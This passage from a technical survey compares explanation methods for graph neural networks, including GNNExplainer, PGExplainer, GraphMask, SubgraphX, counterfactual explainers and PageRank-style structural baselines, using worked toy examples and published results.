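The number of subgraphs is still exponential. Ying and colleagues therefore treat the subgraph as random, with each edge present independently with its own probability. Averaging the network's output over all the random graphs would be no easier, so they run the network once on the average graph, where each edge is weighted by its probability. Jensen's inequality would justify this if the objective were convex. They acknowledge that a neural network's objective isn't convex, and rely on their observation that the optimisation often finds a good explanation anyway.

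The mask is a matrix $M$ of unrestricted numbers, which a sigmoid squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. With $A_c$ as the adjacency matrix of the computation graph and $y$ as the label to be explained, the objective becomes

$$\min_M\; -\log P_\Phi\big(Y = y \mid G = A_c \odot \sigma(M),\, X = X_c\big).$$

On its own, this objective has no reason to drop an edge that does no harm. Most implementations therefore add two penalties, which He, Rafiey and colleagues write out for a mask $\Omega$ with entries $\omega_{ij}$:

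$$\alpha \sum_{(i,j)} \omega_{ij} \;-\; \frac{\beta}{|E|} \sum_{(i,j)} \big[\omega_{ij}\log \omega_{ij} + (1-\omega_{ij})\log(1-\omega_{ij})\big].$$

The $\alpha$ term penalizes the size of the mask. The $\beta$ term penalizes scores that are not close to 0 or 1. Before weighting, a score of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a score of 0.99 adds 0.06.

Gradient descent then adjusts all scores together. If every edge in Ana's circle starts at 0.5, the derivatives of the margin are 2.5 for Ben→Ana, 0.5 for Dan→Ben and −2 for Cleo→Ana, so the first two scores rise and Cleo's falls. How far the scores move depends on the size weight $\alpha$. Leaving the $\beta$ term aside, a penalty of 0.005 per edge, the value Ying and colleagues used in their experiments, keeps both Ben→Ana and Dan→Ben at 1. A penalty of 0.15 pushes Dan→Ben to 0 because keeping the edge then improves the fit by less than the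 penalty, even though the network uses Dan's taste in the same way in both cases.

In the finished mask, Cleo→Ana, which is evidence against the prediction, scores close to 0, and so does Dan→Eve, which cannot affect Ana. GNNExplainer's edge mask has no negative scores, so it does not distinguish such evidence from irrelevant edges. He, Rafiey and colleagues point out that running the method again with the opposite label as the target can remedy this. For Ana, that run would raise the score of Cleo→Ana.

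### GNNExplainer: the feature mask

GNNExplainer learns its feature mask $F$ at the same time. Simply multiplying the features by $F$ would overlook a feature that matters but has a value near 0, since masking a 0 changes nothing. Ying and colleagues instead replace masked features with random values $Z$ drawn from the features of other nodes:

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z) \odot F.$$

Where $F$ is 1, the feature keeps its real value, and where $F$ is 0, the random value replaces it. Ana's features (0, 0) can matter because masking may replace them with somebody else's (1, 0). All nodes share the mask, so it can show that ball games mattered, but not that Ben's taste for them mattered more than Dan's.

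Ying and colleagues train new masks for each prediction, for 100 to 300 steps. They then remove low-scoring edges and keep the connected piece that contains the target node, or the largest connected piece if the prediction concerns the whole graph. Because the optimisation is not convex, two runs on the same prediction can produce different masks.

### Why GNNExplainer is not a black-box method

Every training step of GNNExplainer sends a gradient from the output through the network's layers to the mask, so the method can't be used by someone who can only submit graphs and read off predictions. Ying and colleagues call it model-agnostic, and it does work for any network built from message, aggregation and update steps, but descriptions often misread the term to mean that it treats the network as a black box.

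Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, define a black-box explainer more strictly, as one that may query the model any number of times but may not use back-propagation or the model's parameters. Occlusion, SubgraphX and PGM-Explainer meet this definition, but GNNExplainer does not. GNNExplainer also requires a network that accepts fractional edges. Many implementations don't accept them, so Vu and Thai had to leave GNNExplainer out of their experiment on digit images.

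### PGExplainer: one small network for many predictions

Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, keep GNNExplainer's objective but stop solving it separately for every prediction. Their method, PGExplainer, trains a small neural network that predicts the importance of any edge from the states (embeddings) that the GNN computed for its two ends. For a prediction about node $v$, the edge from $i$ to $j$ gets the value

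$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}\big([h_i;\, h_j;\, h_v]\big),$$

where $h$ stands for a node's final embedding and MLP for the small network. For a prediction about a whole graph, $h_v$ drops out. The probability of keeping the edge is $\sigma(\omega_{ij})$.

Training needs sampled subgraphs, but a plain yes-or-no draw has no useful gradient. PGExplainer draws a random number $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1 and computes an almost binary strength instead:

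$$\hat{e}_{ij} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log \epsilon - \log(1-\epsilon) + \omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right).$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the strength comes to 0 or 1. An edge with $\omega = 1$ has a probability of 0.73. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, its strength is 0.23 at a temperature of 1 and practically 0 at a temperature of 0.1. If $\epsilon$ is 0.5, the strengths at the same two temperatures are 0.73 and 0.99995.

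After training, a new explanation takes one pass over the edges, and Luo and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 108 times over GNNExplainer. They left out feature scores because explaining features resembles the much-studied problem in ordinary neural networks. Because the network is shared, two bonds in a symmetric molecule whose atoms have the same embeddings always get the same score, even if one of them alone would preserve the prediction.

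### GraphMask and hindsight bias

That limit can be an advantage. An explainer that optimises a mask for one known prediction can find a shortcut that preserves the output but does not reflect how the network reached it. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking*, which introduced GraphMask, calls this hindsight bias and demonstrates it on a counting task. A central node has 6 to 12 neighbours, each joined to it by a coloured edge, and the network predicts whether edges of colour $x$ outnumber edges of colour $y$. The network must count both colours, so the correct explanation contains all edges of both.

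| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0% | 16.8% |
| Integrated Gradients | 88.3% | 93.5% |
| GraphMask, optimised separately for each graph | 96.7% | 26.2% |
| GraphMask, trained across graphs | 98.8% | 100.0% |

When the network predicted whether edges of colour $x$ outnumber edges of colour $y$, GNNExplainer kept one edge of colour $x$ and dropped the rest, because one $x$ edge against no $y$ edges preserves the prediction. If $x$ did not outnumber $y$, an empty graph was enough. These explanations are correct in that the retained edges suffice for the prediction, but they omit most of the edges that the network counted.

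GraphMask avoids the shortcut in two ways. Like PGExplainer, it trains a small network across many graphs. It also bases the decision about a message in layer $k$ only on that message and the states of the two nodes in the layer below, so the decision cannot depend on the final answer. PGExplainer lacks this second safeguard because it uses final-layer embeddings, which already reflect the whole computation.

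GraphMask does not simply delete a message, since the change in degree could distort the output. It replaces the message $m$ with a learned constant vector $b$ for that layer:

$$\tilde{m}^{(k)}_{uv} = z^{(k)}_{uv}\, m^{(k)}_{uv} + \big(1 - z^{(k)}_{uv}\big)\, b^{(k)}.$$

Training minimises the number of gates $z$ that stay open while keeping the change in the output within a set tolerance. The gates come from a distribution that can produce exact zeros, so a dropped message has no effect on the output.

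On a question-answering network with three graph layers, GraphMask kept 27% of the edges, about half of them in the bottom layer, and accuracy fell by 0.4%. GNNExplainer, by contrast, gave the bottom layer 4.3% of its total score. Disabling that layer cut accuracy by 26%, against 7% for the top layer, which supports GraphMask's result.

GraphMask returns a nearly binary edge mask for each layer. It does not score features, and getting one score per input edge requires merging the masks across layers.

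### SubgraphX: searching for a connected piece

None of these methods guarantees that the important edges form a connected subgraph. In *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) consider connected subgraphs easier to understand and introduce SubgraphX, which searches for one directly. The search tree starts with the whole graph, or with the computation graph for a prediction about one node. Each step down the tree removes one node and its edges. If this disconnects the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece. A branch ends once the remaining subgraph is small enough.

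Monte Carlo tree search decides which branches to follow. From a piece $\mathcal{N}$, it takes the removal $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(\mathcal{N},a) + \lambda\, R(\mathcal{N},a)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{a'} C(\mathcal{N},a')}}{1 + C(\mathcal{N},a)}.$$

Here $R$ is the score of the piece that remains after the removal, $Q$ is the average score of the final pieces reached through that removal, $C$ counts earlier visits, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search favours rarely tried removals. The highest-scoring small piece becomes the explanation.

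To score a piece, SubgraphX treats it as one player in a game, with every other nearby node as a further player, and computes the piece's Shapley value. With only two players, a piece $S$ and one other node $v$, suppose that the predicted probability is 0.1 with neither, 0.3 with $S$ alone, 0.2 with $v$ alone and 0.9 with both. There are two orders in which to add them:

- $S$ comes first and raises the output from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2.
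- $v$ comes first, and $S$ then raises the output from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7.

Running the network on $S$ alone raises the output by only 0.2, while deleting $S$ from the full graph lowers it by 0.7. The Shapley value of $S$ is the average of the two, 0.45. The Shapley value of $v$ is 0.35, and the two Shapley values add up to the whole rise of 0.8.

The number of combinations grows quickly with more players, so SubgraphX samples 100 of them and includes only nodes whose distance from the piece, in hops, is no more than the network's number of layers. It keeps an absent node's edges but sets its features to zero, because deleting nodes could disturb the network. In Ana's network, Dan's taste therefore still passes through Ben when Ben is "absent", so Ben's score gives him no credit for passing it on.

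Yuan and colleagues timed the methods on 50 molecules with an average of 25 atoms. The last column shows how far the prediction fell when they removed the explanation.

| Method | Time per graph | Fall in prediction |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 77.8 s | 0.55 |
| Same search, sampling from all nodes | 865.4 s | 0.53 |
| Same search, without sampling | over 10 hours | – |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 s | 0.19 |
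| PGExplainer | 0.02 s, after 362 s of training | 0.18 |

At these speeds, PGExplainer takes less total time than GNNExplainer from the 23rd molecule onward, even counting its training. SubgraphX has an advantage in the last column because its Shapley values partly measure how the prediction changes when a piece is removed, while GNNExplainer and PGExplainer optimise for preserving the prediction when everything else is removed.

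SubgraphX returns a set of nodes, which amounts to a hard mask. It does not rank the nodes in the set or score features. Because the set must be connected, SubgraphX cannot report two separate groups at opposite ends of a molecule without also including the atoms between them.

### PGM-Explainer: statistics on random changes

PGM-Explainer runs several hundred to a few thousand trials, in which it replaces the features of randomly chosen nodes with the average over all nodes. It then uses statistical tests to discard nodes that appear unrelated to the prediction, and fits a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities, to the data for the remaining nodes.

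The diagram can show dependence that a list of scores cannot. In an example from Vu and Thai, a node has an estimated 47.2% chance of getting its predicted label when nothing is known about its neighbourhood, and a 65.8% chance when the state of one particular neighbour is known. On a synthetic dataset in which no single neighbour reveals a node's label, PGM-Explainer identified the right nodes with an accuracy of 0.953, compared with 0.612 for GNNExplainer.

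However, the tests that discard nodes check variables in pairs, so they can miss joint effects. If the prediction changes only when exactly one of two nodes changes, and each is equally likely to change or not, neither node on its own is related to the outcome, and the tests can discard both. The theorem that guarantees the selection assumes that such cases do not occur.

PGM-Explainer returns nodes but no edge mask, because the arrows in its diagram represent statistical dependencies, which need not match edges of the input graph. It also changes all of a node's features at once, so it cannot identify which feature mattered.

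### Edges that matter only together

A method that scores edges singly can go wrong in opposite directions. Suppose the output is 1 or 0 and depends on two edges:

| | Occlusion score of each edge | Shapley value of each edge | Fall when both go |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output needs both edges | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Either edge is enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

Occlusion deletes one edge at a time, so it can misjudge edges that act together. If either of two edges is enough for the prediction, occlusion scores both as irrelevant, although deleting both destroys the prediction. If the prediction needs both, their separate scores add up to twice the effect of deleting them together. GNNExplainer adjusts all edges at once, so it can keep both edges when both are needed, but when either is enough, its size penalty favours dropping one.

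Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, start from this problem. Their example is the nitro group, a nitrogen atom with two oxygen atoms, whose contribution as a whole can exceed the sum of its separate bonds. Their method, SeeExplainer, divides the graph into groups before it scores anything:

1. It takes the $\sqrt{n}$ nodes with the most edges as centres, where $n$ is the number of nodes, and assigns every other node to one of them by breadth-first search.
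2. It tries to split each group in two around its two best-connected nodes. The split stands if the two parts' ratios of edges to nodes add up to more than the ratio of the whole group.
3. It repeats this until no group splits any further.

A nitro group has two bonds and three atoms, a bond-to-atom ratio of 0.67. Splitting off one oxygen leaves parts with ratios of 0.5 and 0, which add up to less than 0.67, so the group stays whole. A chain of four atoms has a ratio of 0.75 and splits into two pairs, because the pairs' ratios add up to 1.

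SeeExplainer then applies occlusion to whole groups and to the edges between them. It keeps everything whose removal lowers the output more than removing a single edge does on average, so the user does not have to choose the subgraph's size. The result is a hard subgraph without feature scores.

Chen and colleagues compared SeeExplainer with six other explainers on ten datasets. They scored each explainer by how much the model's output fell when the explanation was removed, minus how much it fell when only the explanation was kept. SeeExplainer scored highest on every dataset for both GIN and GCN. On the Mutagenicity molecules with GIN, it scored 78.6, against 55.6 for the next best explainer and 5.5 for GNNExplainer. Without the groups, its score fell to 47.1, which suggests that they matter.

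The comparison isn't even, though, because SeeExplainer chooses the size of its own explanations. Its score was therefore virtually identical at all five sparsity levels tested, from 50% to 90%. If its explanations were larger than its rivals', size may account for part of the lead. Another weakness is that the groups depend only on the graph's structure. Two distant edges that the network uses together will usually land in different groups, and SeeExplainer will score them separately.

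### Keeping a prediction or flipping it

GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and GraphMask are factual explainers, meaning they search for a part of the input that preserves the prediction, whereas counterfactual explainers search for the smallest change that flips it. Ying and colleagues describe important edges partly in counterfactual terms, as edges whose removal would sharply lower the probability of the prediction, but the objective they optimise is factual.

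For Ana, both aims lead to the same friendship. Keeping only Ben→Ana preserves the ball game prediction, and deleting it flips the prediction. In the fraud detector, the two aims lead to very different results. If the detector reports fraud when its score exceeds 0.5, two of the ten fraudulent neighbours are enough to preserve the report, but reversing it requires deleting nine.

CF-GNNExplainer, from Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), in *CF-GNNExplainer*, pursues the counterfactual aim by deleting edges. It learns a matrix $\hat{P}$ with one number per edge, passes the numbers through a sigmoid, and deletes every edge that comes out below 0.5. The loss has two parts:

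$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(v) = f(\bar{v})\big]\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}\big(f(v),\, g(\bar{v})\big) + \beta\, d(v, \bar{v}).$$

Here $f(v)$ is the original prediction and $f(\bar{v})$ the prediction after the deletions. $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}$ measures how badly the network's output on the changed graph, $g(\bar{v})$, fits the original label, and $d$ counts the deleted edges. While the prediction stays the same, the first term pushes it away from the original label. Once the prediction flips, the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ becomes 0 and only the penalty on deletions remains. The method returns the smallest set of deletions that flipped the prediction at any step. Like GNNExplainer, it needs gradients through the model.

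On three synthetic datasets, CF-GNNExplainer flipped the prediction for most nodes with fewer than three deletions on average, and at least 94% of the deleted edges belonged to the known correct explanation. The user doesn't have to set the explanation's size in advance. The method returns only a list of deleted edges, with no feature scores. For some nodes it finds nothing, for example when a node's own features settle the prediction and deleting edges can't flip it.

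Giorgi, Silvestri and Tolomei (2025), in *COMBINEX*, therefore change edges and features together. Their loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \eta\, \mathcal{L}_{CE} + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_E + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_X,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ pushes the prediction towards a chosen new label, $\eta$ switches that term off once the label is reached, $\mathcal{L}_E$ charges for changes to edges and $\mathcal{L}_X$ for changes to features. COMBINEX treats yes-or-no features differently from continuous ones and keeps both within their permitted ranges. For Ana, it could delete Ben→Ana or change Ben's ball-game feature from 1 to 0, which takes the margin to −1. The setting of $\alpha$ decides which change is cheaper, so the explanation partly reflects that choice. Unlike GNNExplainer's feature mask, the result identifies whose features to change.

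*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) points out that deletions always leave a subgraph of the input, so, like masks, they cannot show the effect of missing edges. Several recent methods also add edges. XPlore, from *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026), uses the model's gradients to choose among added edges, deleted edges and changed features. *ATEX-CF* (2026) finds influential additions using techniques from adversarial attacks, which alter inputs to fool a model. Allowing additions makes the search larger. Ana's circle has four friendships to delete and six missing ones to add, and in a sparse graph with thousands of nodes the missing edges far outnumber the existing ones.

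## What can a structure-based score find without looking at the model?

Gradient-based and perturbation-based explainers have to run the trained network. Distance and PageRank, the two structure-based scores that Amara and colleagues test, need only the graph and the target node.

### Distance

Nodes fewer hops from the target get a higher Distance score. Any formula that decreases with the number of hops $d$ gives the same ranking of nodes, for instance $1/(1+d)$. In Ana's circle, this formula gives Ana a score of 1, Ben and Cleo 0.5, Dan 0.33 and Eve 0.25. Averaging the scores of the two nodes on each edge gives 0.75 for both of Ana's friendships, 0.42 for Ben–Dan and 0.29 for Dan–Eve.

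Ben and Cleo get the same score, although Ben's taste supports the ball game prediction and Cleo's opposes it. Ties are also a problem when the evaluator keeps only some of the edges. If a target has 30 neighbours, all 30 of its edges have the same score, so when the evaluator keeps ten, the software's tie-breaking rule decides which ten.

### Personalised PageRank

Personalised PageRank breaks many of these ties because it also depends on how many edges each node has. Imagine a walker who starts at the target. At every step the walker jumps back to the target with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. A node's score is the share of time that the walker spends there in the long run. Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, built a GNN around this idea. With the transition matrix of the original PageRank, the scores $\pi$ satisfy

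$$\pi = (1-\alpha)\,AD^{-1}\pi + \alpha\, i_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi = \alpha\big(I - (1-\alpha)AD^{-1}\big)^{-1} i_t.$$

Here $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $i_t$ has a 1 for the target and a 0 for every other node.

Take a star, in which a target has four neighbours with no other edges, and set $\alpha = 0.15$. The walker leaves the target with probability 0.85 and picks each neighbour a quarter of the time, so a neighbour's score is $\pi_n = 0.85\,\pi_t/4$. From any neighbour, the walker can only return to the target:

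$$\pi_t = 0.15 + 0.85 \cdot 4\pi_n = 0.15 + 0.7225\,\pi_t.$$

The target therefore gets $0.15/0.2775 \approx 0.54$ and each neighbour about 0.115. These numbers are the same for a methane molecule and for a payment that shares details with four accounts. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 concentrates the score on the target, which then gets 0.67, while each neighbour gets 0.08.

For Ana's circle, with $\alpha = 0.15$ again, the two structural scores compare with Input×Gradient as follows.

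| Person | Distance | PageRank | Input×Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.23 | 2 |
| Cleo | 0.5 | 0.16 | −2 |
| Dan | 0.33 | 0.15 | 1 |
| Eve | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |

PageRank scores Ben higher than Cleo because Ben has a second friend, from whom the walker can return to him. Swapping Ben's and Cleo's tastes would not change the scores. After averaging, the top two friendships are Ana–Ben and Ana–Cleo, and running the network on only those two gives a 2–2 tie.

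Eve gets a positive score because the walker can take any number of steps between restarts. At a restart probability of 0.15, walks of three or more steps account for 61% of the total weight, but a two-layer network can't use walks that long.

The name "PageRank" is also used for more than one formula. Klicpera and colleagues replace $AD^{-1}$ with the normalised matrix of a GCN, in which every node also has an edge to itself. With that matrix, the star's target scores 0.46 and each neighbour scores 0.21.

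### Why a random walk can match a trained network

*Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem that connects such walks to GNNs. It defines the influence of node $y$ on node $x$ as the sum of the absolute derivatives of $x$'s final state with respect to $y$'s input features. Dividing each node's influence on $x$ by the total over all nodes gives the influence distribution of $x$.

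The theorem applies to a GCN with $k$ layers in which each node averages its own state with its neighbours' states. It assumes that every path through the network's ReLU units is active with the same probability $\rho$. Under this assumption, the influence distribution of $x$ equals, in expectation, the distribution of a $k$-step random walk that starts at $x$ and at each step is as likely to stay put as to move to any one neighbour.

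The proof applies the chain rule to every path from $y$ to $x$. Each path contributes the weight matrices of the layers, an on-or-off factor for each ReLU, and a factor of one over the degree for each averaging step. Replacing the on-or-off factors by their probability gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_{xy}] = \rho\, W_k \cdots W_1 \sum_{p} \frac{1}{d_{p,1}\, d_{p,2} \cdots d_{p,k}},$$

where $J_{xy}$ is the matrix of derivatives of $x$'s final state with respect to $y$'s input features, $p$ runs over the paths, and $d_{p,l}$ is the degree of the node that path $p$ visits at layer $l$, counting that node's edge to itself. The sum is exactly the probability that the walk ends at $y$. All nodes share the weight matrices, so these cancel in the normalisation, whatever the network has learned.

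Ana's network has no ReLU, so every path is always active. If it averaged instead of summing, the theorem would hold exactly, and Ana's influence distribution would be 39% Ana, 28% Cleo, 22% Ben and 11% Dan. Saliency would return these proportions for either sport and for any weights that do not all cancel out.

Cleo ranks above Ben here, but personalised PageRank reverses their order. The theorem supports a walk with as many steps as the network has layers, whereas PageRank mixes walks of all lengths. As layers accumulate, the plain walk converges to a distribution that no longer depends on its starting node. Klicpera and colleagues introduced restarts, which return the walk to that node, to preserve the local neighbourhood. In their network, which spreads predictions by personalised PageRank, the influence of one node on another is proportional to the PageRank score.

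For the standard GCN, which scales messages by the degrees of both nodes, Xu and colleagues derive nearly the same result, except that the weight of a node $y$ changes by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{\deg(y)}$. They call the difference small, especially when the degrees of $x$ and $y$ are close. But it is not small around hubs, since the factor for a node with 100 edges is one fifth of the factor for a node with four. As evidence that the theory roughly holds after training, they show heat maps of trained GCNs that look like those of random walks from the same nodes.

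### Where the match breaks down

Xu and colleagues note that for networks such as GAT, their proof leads to a biased random walk, with attention weights in place of the equal probabilities. These weights come from the trained model, so the graph alone is not enough to compute the walk. Residual connections, which add a node's previous state back in, correspond to a lazy walk that tends to stay where it is.

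Training makes ReLU units respond to some features and not to others, so paths are not equally likely to be active. Suppose that Ana's averaging network has a single hidden unit, ReLU(ball games − 2 × water sports). The unit is on for Ben, whose own circle likes ball games, and off for Ana and Cleo. Only paths through Ben's hidden state remain, so Ana, Ben and Dan each have a third of the influence and Cleo has none. The random walk gives Cleo 28% and Dan 11%.

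The theorem describes sensitivity to a node as a whole, so it misses weights that favour some features. If a network relies heavily on a payment's amount and ignores its currency, two neighbours at the same position have the same expected influence, even if one has a suspicious amount and the other only an unusual currency. What each neighbour contributes depends on its features, which the walk doesn't include.

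**Signed evidence.** Walk probabilities are never negative, so Cleo's evidence against ball games can only count as weaker support. Networks can also combine routes with opposite signs. *Reachability is not enough* (Bianchi, 2026) points out that diffusion with non-negative weights amounts to an average over random walks because contributions cannot cancel. This does not apply to Chebyshev filters, which combine positive and negative contributions.

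The result holds in expectation over the on-and-off patterns of the ReLUs, but an explainer has to account for the prediction on one input, which has only one pattern. The proof also averages signed derivatives, although the definition uses absolute values, so derivatives with opposite signs under different patterns can cancel.

Distance also matters less to some networks than a random walk implies. A walk goes back and forth, so after 16 steps on an ordinary graph, most walkers are only about four hops from the start. Bianchi measured how far influence extends in trained networks and found that models with similar reach used distant information very differently. In one of the paper's tasks, the network must copy a label from a marked node on a ring to the node directly opposite. The marked node alone determines the answer, but distance and personalised PageRank both give it the lowest score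 on the ring.

### Differences that a structural score cannot register

A structural score depends only on the graph, the target and perhaps $\alpha$. Two networks trained on the same graph therefore get identical explanations, even if one relies on friendships and the other only on Ana's own features. The explanation is also the same whether the question is "why a ball game?" or "why not water sports?", and whether the prediction is correct or wrong. If Ben gives up ball games, Ana's prediction flips but the scores don't change.

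Neither score produces a node-feature mask. In the eBay transaction graph that Amara and colleagues study, each transaction has 114 features and connects to accounts, payment tokens, email addresses, IP addresses and shipping addresses. PageRank scores none of the features. It also gives a payment token and a shipping address the same score if they occupy equivalent positions in the graph, although in eBay's experience a shared token is usually stronger evidence of spreading fraud than the other shared details.

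*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that score input features, describes two sanity checks for this kind of independence. One replaces the model's weights with random values, and the other trains the model on shuffled labels. An attribution that doesn't change under the first check "is not explaining the model". Distance and PageRank fail both checks because they are computed without the model.

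*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied the weight check to a network modelled on the weather forecaster GraphCast, using five random sets of weights. For predictions about Hurricane Laura, the random networks' Integrated Gradients explanations resembled each other more than they resembled the trained network's. This held for both 50 random targets and the 50 targets with the largest errors, and Input×Gradient also did well. Distance would give the same explanations for the trained and random networks because it doesn't use their weights.

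An explainer that uses the model's weights can still fail the weight check. Guided Backpropagation and Deconvolution are the best-known examples. An attribution can also pass the check, by changing with the weights, and still be uninformative.

### Is it an explanation at all?

A structure-based score cannot show what the model computes. It may happen to pick the edges that a network uses, but it would have picked the same ones had the network used others. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, similarly concludes that an explanation that random weights leave unchanged is probably generic and reveals little about the model's decision logic. A good evaluation score would not change this conclusion. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* reports that even GNNs designed to explain themselves can return explanations unrelated to how they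 infer labels, and that most faithfulness metrics can fail to detect this.

Structural scores are still useful as a baseline. Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (*Distill n' Explain*, 2023) ranked nodes by the entries of the cube of a GCN's normalised adjacency matrix, which is roughly a three-step walk. On six synthetic datasets, this ranking recovered between 90.4% and 99.9% of the nodes in the ground-truth explanations. It beat every explainer they applied to a three-layer GCN, including GNNExplainer, which recovered between 64.7% and 89.2%. It also reached 93.0% and 99.6% on two datasets that other researchers had designed to be harder.

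In *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022), a simple baseline built from the target's immediate neighbourhood was more accurate than CF-GNNExplainer on one of three synthetic datasets. According to *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022), even random nodes or edges can recover the expected answer on some benchmarks.

A high score on these datasets is no evidence that an explainer has extracted anything from the model unless the explainer beats such a baseline. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes, as one pitfall of comparing GNN explainers, that an explainer can get a good result by doing something trivial and unrelated to the network's reasoning. PageRank's results also call for caution, since it ranked first on the synthetic graphs of Amara and colleagues but not on their real ones.

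Whether structural scores are a useful guide depends on what the user wants to explain. Someone who asks why a label is true, rather than why a network predicted it, doesn't need a faithful account of the network. If people catch a disease from their contacts, for example, a patient's contacts are a sensible place to look for the source, even without a model. This works only if a node's label depends on nearby nodes, which a structural score cannot test.

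PageRank takes little compute, so it can also narrow a search. *Dynamic Shapley Computation* (2026) uses it to estimate which training nodes have a non-negligible influence on a GNN's prediction. Similarly, an evaluator could keep the 100 highest-ranked edges of a computation graph with 2,000 and run occlusion only on those, which takes 101 runs instead of 2,001. On the ring, this shortcut would discard the decisive node, which ranks last, before occlusion could test it.

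## When do the three families give the same answer, and what separates them?

On a simple enough network, explainers with different procedures return identical scores. Two small graphs are enough to show where the scores start to differ. In both, a target node receives one message from each neighbour, and every edge has a weight $\omega$ that is 1 in the real graph and 0 if the edge is deleted.

### Example A: a plain sum

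The target has four neighbours with the values +1, +1, −1 and 0, and the network adds them up:

$$z = \omega_1 + \omega_2 - \omega_3 + 0\cdot\omega_4.$$

The output is 1, and the network predicts the positive class because $z$ is above 0.

| Method | Edge to +1 | Edge to +1 | Edge to −1 | Edge to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients on edges | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
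| Shapley values | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Saliency on node features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PageRank | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.115 |

The first four rows agree because each edge adds a fixed amount, regardless of the other edges. The derivative for an edge equals its neighbour's value, and deleting the edge lowers the output by that value. Integrated Gradients averages a constant derivative, and Shapley values average a gain that is the same whatever order the edges are added in.

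GNNExplainer searches for the mask that makes the predicted class most likely. Keeping only the edges to the two positive neighbors raises the output from 1 to 2 and, after a sigmoid, the probability from 0.73 to 0.88. The edge to the −1 neighbor lowers the output and the edge to the 0 neighbor only adds to the size penalty, so both edges end with a mask weight of 0.

Saliency gives all four neighbours the same score, even though it is a gradient method like the edge gradient. It takes the derivative with respect to a neighbour's value, and adding 1 to any of the four values raises the sum by 1. Input×Gradient multiplies this derivative by the value, which again gives 1, 1, −1 and 0.

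Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. The person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, local scores, and these show that the next dollar should go into the second investment. They call each investment's contribution to the final capital a global score, and this ranks the first investment higher, at $105,000 against $10,000.

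PageRank ties the neighbours for an unrelated reason, which is that all four occupy the same position in the graph. Distance does the same.

### Example B: a sum with a ceiling

Now the target has three neighbours with the values 1, 1 and 0, and the output cannot exceed 1:

$$z = \min(1,\; \omega_1 + \omega_2 + 0\cdot\omega_3).$$

Either useful neighbour alone is enough to bring the output to its maximum. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a network that saturates in this way to show that gradient-based and perturbation-based methods can both miss saturated inputs.

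| Method | Edge to 1 | Edge to 1 | Edge to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saliency on node features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from an empty graph | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| GNNExplainer | 1 (or 0) | 0 (or 1) | 0 |
| PageRank | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.153 |

Family membership no longer explains which methods agree. The edge gradient matches occlusion, a perturbation method, but differs from Integrated Gradients, which is also gradient-based.

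Ancona and colleagues give a formula that accounts for this. They rewrite occlusion as an average of gradients, which for edge weights becomes

$$\mathrm{Occ}(e) = \int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial z}{\partial \omega_e}\right|_{\omega_e = t,\ \text{all others} = 1} dt,$$

provided that deleting an edge has the same effect as setting its weight to 0. All three methods therefore read the same derivative, but at different places:

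- The edge gradient reads it once, at the full graph. The sum there is 2, well past the ceiling, and the derivative is 0.
- Occlusion averages it while one edge fades and the others stay at full strength. The sum never falls below 1, so the derivative is 0 all the way.
- Integrated Gradients averages it while all edges grow together from nothing. The sum is $2\alpha$, so each useful edge has a derivative of 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards, which averages to 0.5.

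The first two methods also disagree when the target has a single neighbour with the value 2. The edge gradient is still 0 because the sum is above the ceiling, but occlusion and Integrated Gradients both return 1.

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, instead fixes the problem by comparing each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passing the differences backward. Relative to an empty reference, the output rises by 1, and DeepLIFT assigns 0.5 to each of the two useful inputs in a single backward pass.

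### Why a learned mask can keep either edge

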